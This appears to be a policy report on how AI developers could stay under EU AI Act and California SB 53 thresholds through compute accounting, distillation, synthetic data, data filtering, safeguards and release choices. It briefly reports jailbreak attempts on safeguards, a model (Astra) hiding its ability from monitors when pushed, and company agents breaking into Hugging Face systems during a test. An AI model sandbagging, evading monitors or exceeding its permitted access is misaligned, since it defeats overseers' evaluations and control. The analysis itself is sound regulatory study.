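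A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose the 9-trillion-token run took 6.07 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 50 percent of peak speed, the estimate is again 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. At 45 percent it is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a small error in one input can move the estimate across the threshold.

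The Commission accepts either method, as long as the provider believes its figure is accurate within 30 percent. A company that honestly reports 9.6 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.25 × 10^25. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it is nearly three times as large as the cut that took the company below the threshold. To be below 10^25 even if it used 30 percent more compute than it reported, the company would have to report no more than 7.7 × 10^24.

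A company that picks its assumptions to get a low compute estimate is no longer giving its best judgement, and has moved from avoidance towards evasion. Better rules for counting compute cannot reveal a run that a company conceals.

### What a 10 percent cut costs

The company loses very little by dropping the ninth trillion tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a scaling law from a 2022 study by researchers at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla paper. In their version, a model's error on unseen text falls as compute rises, with an exponent of 0.15. If a developer cuts compute by 10 percent, the error becomes

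0.9^(−0.15) ≈ 1.016

times what it was, an increase of 1.6 percent. The cut from 9 to 8 trillion tokens is slightly larger, 11 percent, and costs about 1.8 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a change of less than about 2 percent as too small to detect with confidence, because the error measurements themselves vary by around 1 percent.

Even 1.8 percent is probably too high. The Chinchilla formula includes a floor of error that no amount of training removes, and the exponent applies only to the error above that floor. With the study's published constants, the error above the floor is less than a tenth of the total for a model of this size, so dropping the trillion tokens would raise the total error by about 0.2 percent.

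These estimates need some caution because the DeepMind researchers fitted their formula to models much smaller than this one. The formula predicts error on general text rather than practical abilities, and it assumes that the missing tokens are typical of the rest, although a sensible company would drop the worst ones. It is also unreliable for specialised training. Skipping the mathematics stage instead would have saved less compute but might have reduced the model's mathematical ability much more.

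Still, if nobody can measure the difference in the model, nobody should expect the model to be safer.

### What the EU and California count

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. It includes both integer and floating-point operations. The EU guidelines do not mention integer operations, and they count floating-point operations equally at any precision, so a developer cannot lower its EU total by training with lower-precision floating-point numbers.

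The Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what they may leave out.

| Source of the model's abilities | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own later training | Counts, before and after release | Counts |
| Later training by another company | Matters above one third of the original compute | Unclear whether that company must add the original run |
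| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | No express rule |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | No express rule |
| Merging or reusing earlier models | The compute behind the reused parameters counts | Probably a material modification; no rule for merging several models |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | Does not count | No express rule |
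| Extra computation when the model answers | No rule adds it | No rule adds it |

The gaps in the California column may matter less for now, because the threshold is ten times higher and the worked example would have to be ten times larger before they decided whether SB 53 applied. But a developer at 9.6 × 10^25 operations would have to settle these questions for itself under the statute, and it would be natural to settle them in its own favour.

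### When another company continues the training

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer continues training the old one and treats the extra compute as separate. They wrote mainly about President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. Under the EU rules and SB 53, a developer can't do this alone, because all of its own training counts.

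A separate EU rule applies when a different company continues the training. Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes what the model can do or the risk it poses. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

| Original model | One third of it | Compute used by the modifier | Total behind the new model | Position of the modifier |
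|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
| 9.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.29 × 10^25 | Provider; the total is above 10^25, so the systemic-risk presumption applies |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.59 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.61 × 10^25 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |

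In the top row, 1.27 × 10^25 operations went into the new model, but no company has to treat it as a systemic-risk model. The original developer stopped at 9.6 × 10^24. The modifier used less than a third of that amount, so on the working test it isn't a provider. If the original developer had done the same extra training, it would have crossed the 10^25 threshold after the first 4 × 10^23 operations.

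Two companies would find it hard to arrange this deliberately, because training on behalf of the provider counts as the provider's own, and the Commission treats control over the model's weights as an important sign of who is really modifying it. But the same outcome can occur without any arrangement if one company publishes its weights and an unconnected company downloads them and continues training.

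The guidelines also do not specify how to treat a chain of modifications. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30 percent to the training compute already used. A model that began at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP ends at 2.1 × 10^25, although no company has added a third. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could consider the whole chain, but it has not committed to doing so.

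A modifier gains nothing by not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't find out or estimate this figure for a systemic-risk model, its limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original model took 5 × 10^25, the limit based on the true figure would have been about 1.7 × 10^25, five times higher. For other general-purpose models, the substitute limit is a third of 10^23.

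The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and its *General FAQ* presents the high limit as a way to let most developers build on existing models without new duties. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a limit of 15 percent. By their reading of the scaling law, a developer needs about 14.4 percent more compute to reduce a model's error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they consider detectable. They would ignore all fine-tuning below 15 percent, partly because regulators couldn't follow it all. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

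The 15 percent figure is less exact than it looks. If the exponent applies only to the error above the floor, a 2 percent fall in total error would take several times the original compute. Fine-tuning data are also chosen for particular tasks, so gains on those tasks can be much larger than a scaling law for general text predicts. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves give three families of fine-tuned models as examples. All three improved on tests after extra training that used less than 10 percent of the original compute. They also cite a method that drastically improved performance with only 0.1 to 1 percent.

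The proposal would also loosen the rule for the company in the worked example. The mathematics stage uses about 8 percent as much compute as the main run, so it would no longer count, and the model's total would stay at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company could add as much as 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of uncounted training, for a real total of 1.1 × 10^25. The EU's cumulative count is therefore stricter than the proposal for a single developer, although its one-third test is looser for others who modify the model.

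SB 53 could produce the opposite problem from the EU's. Read literally, the statute might add the compute from a model's original training run to the compute used to modify it. A small firm that slightly adjusts an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then have a frontier model of its own. Legislators probably did not want this, but the statute sets no minimum size for a modification.

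### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The student can be much smaller and still acquire a good part of the teacher's ability. The Commission lets the developer leave out the compute that trained the teacher when counting the student's training compute. The compute used to produce the teacher's outputs presumably counts, at least if the outputs are private, because the Commission counts compute used to generate private synthetic data.

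Suppose the company returns to its original plan and trains the 200-billion-parameter model on all 9 trillion tokens, using 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. It doesn't release this model, but uses it as a teacher to generate a trillion tokens of training data. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because it doesn't update the model's parameters, so this step uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 40-billion-parameter student model on 9 trillion tokens, including the generated data, using 2.16 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute counted for the student, including generating the data, is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. With the teacher's training included, the total is 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP.

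Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model. The AI Act's exclusion for research models might not cover it, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally in a process that is essential to a product or service for others. Training a commercial student model could count as such a process, though the Commission does not include it among its examples.

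How much this gap matters depends on how good the student is. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and suggest lowering the thresholds to match, to 10^24 in the EU. Their evidence for such a large reduction is rather weak. Some of it shows only that students are smaller than teachers, not that they are as good. In a more direct comparison they reproduce, distilled language models reached the same performance with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They also rely on two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, that speed up reinforcement learning by reusing trained agents. These matched the earlier performance with around a tenth of the compute or less, but that reduction may not carry over to the main training run of a language model.

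Reducing training compute by a factor of 2.5 would be more than enough to keep the run below the threshold. The planned total would fall from 1.08 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the company already had a suitable teacher model whose training it could leave out of the total.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the resources used to make a teacher model toward the total for a model distilled from it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of making R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek distilled from to improve V3. (DeepSeek had built R1 on the base version of V3, which complicates the accounting.) Casper and colleagues argue that if developers can put most of a project's cost into an exempt activity and report only the rest, a legal threshold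 will give them a reason to do so.

One teacher model may have hundreds of students, some small enough to run on a phone. However, if all of the teacher's training compute counted towards each of them, nearly every student of a frontier model would be presumed to carry systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposal, to regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, has the same effect. The Commission's exclusion avoids this, but it treats the phone model and a near-copy of the teacher alike. A rule based on how close the student's capabilities are to the teacher's would be more accurate, though it would require testing capabilities as well as counting compute.

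### Synthetic data

The company could generate ten trillion tokens with its large model and keep only the best trillion for training. Generating all ten trillion would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the European Commission would count all of it, because the company had to produce the rejected text to find the good text. If the trillion tokens it kept were among the 8 trillion used in the smaller run, the total would rise from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP.

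The company could bring the total back to 9.6 × 10^24 by making the data public. Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from other text on the internet. This makes sense for data that somebody else published years ago, but the guidelines make no exception for data that a developer publishes itself shortly before using them. Casper and colleagues noticed the general problem and suggested that developers still count resources they released themselves within, say, the six months before starting on the model. Without such a rule, publication is a lawful way to reduce the count, though it also gives competitors the data, which should deter most companies.

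The rule for failed work is less clear. A provider must count samples that it rejects while keeping others from the same batch, but it may leave out a failed data-generation experiment whose results it discards. If a provider generates ten batches and uses one, it could call the other nine either rejected samples or failed experiments. In the example, that choice changes the compute total by 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

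Casper and colleagues point out that developers can also replace model-generated training text with text written by people. Human-written text costs a great deal but requires no compute, while model-generated text costs less but requires a great deal of compute. A developer near a compute threshold can therefore stay below it by hiring more writers.

### Building on earlier models

Developers can also combine trained models or grow a small one into a larger one. The Commission counts the compute used to train any parameters they reuse. If a company trains three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their parameters, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the averaging takes almost no computation. This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large project into several parts that each fall below it.

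Model expansion can reduce the compute a training run actually uses. A developer trains a small model first and uses its parameters as part of a larger one, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of the saving, which ranged from 20 to 76 percent. For the planned run of 1.08 × 10^25, even a 20 percent saving would bring the total down to 8.6 × 10^24, and a 76 percent saving would bring it down to 2.6 × 10^24. Most of the experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than this one, so the saving at the frontier could be quite different.

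One proposal would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 if the regulator wants to be careful. The aim is fair, since two equally capable models should face the same duties however they were trained. But the proposal requires an official estimate of how much compute each technique saves, and developers constantly combine techniques and invent new ones. Once everyone uses a technique, there is no obvious standard method to compare it with. Regularly lowering the general threshold would bring much of the same benefit with fewer arguments.

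The Commission also excludes compute used for research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. A company could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments, discover a better training method, and count only the final run. Casper and colleagues would include much more of this work. If a company trains several versions of a model and keeps the best, they consider all of that training part of making the chosen model. They accept that basic research shared among many projects is a grey area, and it seems hard to divide fairly.

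### More computation for each answer

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute when it answers questions. The model might reason at length before it replies, or write many answers and select the best. In tests that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, generating ten times as many attempted solutions to mathematics problems improved a model's performance as much as using five times the training compute. In programming, a thousandfold increase in attempts had about the same effect as more than a hundred times the training compute.

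They estimate that, in general, using a hundred to a thousand times more computation per request can make up for using about a hundred times less in training. On that basis, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26. Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 would count the extra computation towards the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of the three takes account of computation at the time of use.

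Cost limits how much computation developers can use for each answer. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that uses a thousand times the computation costs a dollar. Few people would pay that for help with an email, but many would pay it for a difficult proof or to find a flaw in a bank's software. Using more computation per answer is therefore more practical for the specialised, valuable tasks that worry regulators than for mass use. It also works best where a computer can check the answers, as it can with much mathematics and code.

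Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high computation per request into an equivalent amount of training computation and adding it to the model's total. In their example, a developer takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and raises its computation per request from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, though it is four, and treat it as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training computation, which brings the model's total to 10^26 FLOP.

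The slip doesn't affect the principle. The proposal's more basic problem is that the amount of computation a model uses per answer is a setting, whereas the total used to train it is fixed. The same model could move from below the threshold to above it because a customer asked it to think for longer. The customer, or a company that builds on the model, may choose the setting without the developer knowing. A regulator would probably do better to test the model with a generous allowance of computation. The Commission can already consider a model's benchmark results and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it.

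The EU count includes computation at the time of use in one case. If the company saves the model's long, careful answers and trains a later version on them, the answers become synthetic data, and the company must count the computation used to generate them unless it publishes them.

### How to count without discouraging safety work

Casper and colleagues summarise their approach in seven principles. A developer should count everything it spends on a project, but not free resources that others have published or work done only to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates, but it must file an itemised report that an auditor can check. The law should have separate triggers for money and compute, either of which is enough, and regulators should update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

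Casper and colleagues meant their principle of counting everything as a reply to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. In its guidance, the Forum had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out abandoned branches of development. The Commission took a middle course. It counts rejected data and reused models, as Casper and colleagues would, but leaves out teacher models and most failed experiments. It also leaves out recomputation, in which chips repeat an earlier calculation to save memory. This seems harmless, since the repeated calculation doesn't add to what the model learns.

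The separate spending trigger would cover a developer that replaced synthetic data with paid writers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, instead required a new model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a developer could have avoided the definition by staying below either threshold.

Safety training can push a model over the threshold. The principle about safety work addresses this side effect, which the other rules make worse. Suppose the company has skipped the mathematics stage and finished its main run at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving 4 × 10^23 below the threshold. Its safety staff want to use 5 × 10^23 to train the model to refuse requests for help with crimes. If that training counts, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^25 and the model becomes a systemic-risk model.

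The EU rules allow this result. The Commission exempts tests and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, so a company can test its model as much as it likes. But the Commission counts any compute that directly updates the parameters, including refusal training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whatever their purpose. A company determined to stay below the threshold would have to cut compute elsewhere or do less safety training.

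It is hard to say how often this would happen. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the main run. At that rate, the company would need less than 10^23 operations for fine-tuning and would easily stay below the threshold. The conflict arises only for a developer very close to the threshold, but a developer trying to avoid the threshold is likely to be that close.

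Developers could easily abuse an exemption for safety work. Training with human feedback can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and also make it better at following instructions, and the developer could describe the whole stage as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt an activity only if it has no side effect on capabilities, with a written justification for an auditor to check. Much useful safety training would probably fail this test. The exemption would still cover narrow cases such as filtering images of child abuse out of the training data, and a more generous regulator could allow a small, fixed amount of compute for mixed work.

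### Whether the EU rules changed in 2026

The one-third rule and the presumption at 10^25 were still in the European Commission's FAQ in April 2026. Whether they changed after that is slightly uncertain, because Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update, dates guidelines on the scope of the rules for general-purpose models to 18 July 2026. The Commission issued the guidelines described here on 18 July 2025, so the later date may well be a mistake. The update describes no change to how providers count compute.

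The Commission has reserved the right to revise the guidelines and expects the list of exclusions to change as technology does. A developer that plans a training run around today's exclusion for teacher models could find that the Commission counts them next year, while its own model is still on the market and still in training.

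## Changing what a model can do and how it is released

A capability trigger depends on what the finished model can do, so trimming a training run by a few percent does not avoid it. A developer whose model is too good at hacking could train it so that it never learns the skill. It could also add safeguards that block dangerous requests, or limit who can use the model. Each of these can make a release safer, but only the change in training makes the model itself less capable. Safeguards and access limits therefore do not change the result when a regulator tests the model without safeguards.

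### Filtering dangerous text out of the training data

The best evidence that developers can keep an ability out of a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with documents related to biological threats removed.

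The filter first checked each document against a list of keywords. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest, 8.42 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and kept those it rated harmless. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

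The researchers then asked the models harmless questions related to dangerous work, on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The filtered models did no better than guessing on a version of the test that hid the list of possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, and the models still resisted after 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives the usual explanation,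 that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model.

The attack was fairly small, though. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so the results do not show how much a government or a large company could recover.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, had picked up some French from occasional French quotations in them, which suggested that short passages matter. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The effect of filtering grew with model size. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text would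 need only one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the word-filtered model's error on medical writing. It would need about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed. The word-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This counts against the worry about filtering that a model needs some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

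Filters also make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that one classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their method keeps the text and confines what the model learns from it. During training, text labelled as biology can change only a small reserved part of the network, which the developer later sets to zero. Unlabelled text about the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved part too, so labelling errors do less damage. On a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed general learning by 6 percent.

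With this method, the model has the unwanted ability until the developer zeroes the reserved part, and the developer could keep a copy from before that step. Officials who accepted that the reduced model was below the threshold for review would also have to ask what had happened to the full model.

All these models are tiny by commercial standards. The largest took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. O'Brien and colleagues also note that their test measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what somebody would need to make a weapon. The same researchers found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives little more detail, referring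 only to filtering methods "including deduplication and classification" in its description of the training data.

Filtering can also take a developer below a compute threshold by accident. O'Brien and colleagues kept compute the same across models by repeating some of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. If the company with the planned run of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP filtered out 8.42 percent of its tokens and did not replace them, it would finish at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, with a model that actually knew less about biological weapons.

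### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

None of the European or American rules has a capability trigger for biology alone. The order behind the US framework refers to cyber capability. A developer probably can't filter that out as neatly as biological capability, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in software.

Anthropic has tried at least once to reduce a model's cyber capabilities. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, a week after announcing Project Glasswing, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities during training. It gave no measure of the effect in the announcement. According to the blog cozypet, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing software vulnerabilities, compared with 73.8 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus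 4.7 Part 1*, also considered the two models similar at cyber tasks.

Opus 4.7 is better at programming than Opus 4.6, so a flat cyber score may mean that Anthropic succeeded in holding the skill back. It may also mean that the effort did little and that the test doesn't measure whatever had improved. O'Brien and colleagues could separate such effects because they had also trained a version of their models without filtering. No company is likely to pay to train a second version of a frontier model for comparison.

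Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. It finds vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5 but is far worse at turning them into working attacks. Opus 5 is also cheaper than Mythos 5, so the missing training may explain only part of that gap.

The gap makes the model less dangerous, since a defender mainly needs to find flaws and an attacker has to exploit them. Whether it would put the model below a cyber trigger depends on the benchmark. Opus 5 would score close to Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, but far below it on a test of completing attacks. The American benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which of these tests it resembles.

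### Safeguards around an unchanged model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest case of adding safeguards without changing the underlying model. Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describe the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5's classifiers cover hacking, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

On Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 made no progress when classifiers were blocking its answers. Anthropic also claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model in the world. Fable 5 would fall below any cyber threshold if the trigger applied to the product the public can use, but it would be as far above the threshold as Mythos 5 if the trigger applied to the underlying model.

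There are good reasons to apply the trigger to the model. Anthropic did not try to evade the safeguards in those cyber tests. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request), although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Within days of the launch, the government learned of the narrower jailbreak found at Amazon. Axios reported that Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, could not complete the high-risk ones, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later tests of that model.

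Developers also change their safeguards often. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, a task that Fable 5 restricted more tightly. A regulator who gave credit for safeguards would have to test the product again after each such update, even if the underlying model had not changed.

The main objection is that a developer can spend heavily on safeguards and still face review. This would be unfair if exceeding the trigger barred the developer from releasing the model, but it is much less of a problem if the trigger only starts a review and the safeguards count in the decision that follows.

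OpenAI's own safety policy works roughly like that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

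Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on them, Astra discovered and used two others that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

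OpenAI says its published results show what Astra can do with the access given to approved security users under a programme called Daybreak Blue, not what the default version can do. The company rated the model on its underlying ability and released it two days later, on 3 September, because it considered the safeguards strong enough. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers then check the requests that the model does not refuse.

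OpenAI restricts what the public version of GPT-6 Astra can do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says this version is limited to defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, and is blocked from writing attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features at first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government, but the company declined to name the organisations.

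Limiting access in this way lowers the risk of misuse, because a company can check who its testers are and watch what they do. It doesn't change Astra's rating, and for the testers the model is still at the Critical level in practice.

Anthropic handles biology in much the same way. It judges that its latest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A single judgement covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because they have identical weights. The company considers safeguards only when it decides what each group of users may do.

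These levels are company policy, so crossing one does not bring a developer under any government's review. They have some legal weight in California, where large developers must publish their safety frameworks. According to the National Law Review, a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised to test its models without safeguards, but quietly tested the public version instead, would risk that penalty.

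### What the test allows

Even when a model has no safeguards, its test results depend on how hard the testers work to draw out its abilities, so there is no single fixed level of ability for a regulator to measure.

Further training is the easiest case to quantify. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on biology to measure how quickly the knowledge returned. One model had been treated with a common unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after training, and it returned to normal after 13 million tokens. A model trained on lightly filtered text took 85 million tokens. The model trained on more strictly filtered text and the one trained with the method that uses a reserved part of the network each took 92 million. A tester who allowed 10 million tokens of retraining would find that all four models still lacked some of the knowledge. At 50 million, only the model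 treated with unlearning would have recovered, and at 100 million, all four would have.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well once the abstract was in front of them. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no defence held when the researchers combined extra training with the open-book test. A search tool could therefore take a filtered model back above a knowledge-based trigger. (O'Brien and colleagues add that if the information is so easy to find, a person could also search for it without the model.)

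Better tools can raise a model's score without any change to its parameters. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, equipped with protein design software, matched or beat skilled human operators in an internal study. Developers also let users choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and Anthropic's charts show that Opus 5's results change with this setting. A developer could therefore honestly report the results of a test run at low effort without tools, and those results could still understate what the model can do for a customer who uses tools and a higher effort setting.

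The choice of questions also matters. Android Central reports that Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, another test of attack writing, compared with its perfect score on ExploitBench. A poor test can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the four-option biology test they started from, so they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

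Testers can often also choose between versions of a model. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and gives outside evaluators models with the safety training, without it, or both. The version without safety training is better for judging whether a model has reached a capability trigger, because refusing a task and failing it get the same score. Models can also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to do so in tests, could hide its ability without the company's monitors detecting it.

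### Which duties survive a change of release

A developer can change the terms of release without changing the model or its safeguards. The table compares the main release options for a model above the relevant compute thresholds. Of the state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026, but New York's and Illinois's follow the same general pattern.

| Choice | EU AI Act | US federal framework (voluntary) | California SB 53 |
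|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Usually no duties, unless others' products or services depend on the model | No release for a review to precede | No transparency report; other duties remain |
| No release in the EU | No duties for the developer | No known effect | No effect |
| Open weights | Systemic-risk duties remain | Reportedly outside the framework | Publication counts as deployment |
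| Preview for selected users | Duties apply once a user in the EU is supplied commercially | Up to 30 days of government access come first | Transparency report, unless access is only for development or evaluation |
| Training in a small subsidiary | No effect | No known effect | Affiliates' revenue counts |

### Keeping a model in-house

Huijts notes that internal research models generally fall outside the AI Act, so a developer that never releases its model avoids most of the European rules. But the Commission makes an exception for models that are essential to a product or service for others, so an AI company that used an unreleased model to run or maintain its paid chatbot might have duties for that model.

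Under SB 53, a developer must report critical safety incidents even if it never sells the model. Several kinds of incident can happen without any customers, and the National Law Review's list includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must still produce a safety framework and summaries of the risks from internal use.

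SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and they can sue if it does. This protection matters more for an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot test it and may not know it exists.

The federal voluntary framework provides for review before release, so the government has no obvious date on which to ask for a model that never leaves the company. Export controls could still apply. Under the theory behind the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which the department has not publicly abandoned, a laboratory with foreign staff could need a licence for a model it never sells.

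Internal use removes the risk that customers misuse a model, but the developer's own systems can still do harm. OpenAI says a model could take unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. Its own agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. Ziosi and colleagues expect California to face a related problem if AI systems automate AI research, which a company could do entirely in-house.

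### Withholding a model from one market

The AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the Union market, wherever they are based. An American developer can avoid the Act's duties for a model by not offering it in the Union. To make the exclusion credible, the developer would have to block European customers and write terms of use that forbid them to use the model. If it clearly excludes the Union and another company still builds the model into a product for sale there, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. That company would then have a provider's duties for a model it did not train and may not be able to examine.

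A developer can't avoid rules as easily inside the United States by refusing customers in a particular state. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by training and does not mention where it sells the model, so the law would still cover a San Francisco company that refused Californian customers. A large developer with no staff or computers in New York might stay outside that state's filing rule by refusing customers there, but it would lose their revenue to avoid filing a short form. No known part of the federal framework depends on where a company sells its model.

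Withholding a model from a market protects people there from only some of its risks. If a chatbot weren't available in Europe, Europeans would be less exposed to its bad advice, but a hacker outside Europe could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

### Publishing the weights

The European and American approaches differ most on open models. In talks over the federal framework, the administration reportedly wanted to cover only closed models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework includes a statement that it should not be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. If so, a developer can avoid review by publishing its model's weights.

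This result is strange from a safety perspective. When officials objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off for every user. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove most of its safeguards with a little extra training. A regulator who wanted to see dangerous models before release would have more reason to look at the open ones.

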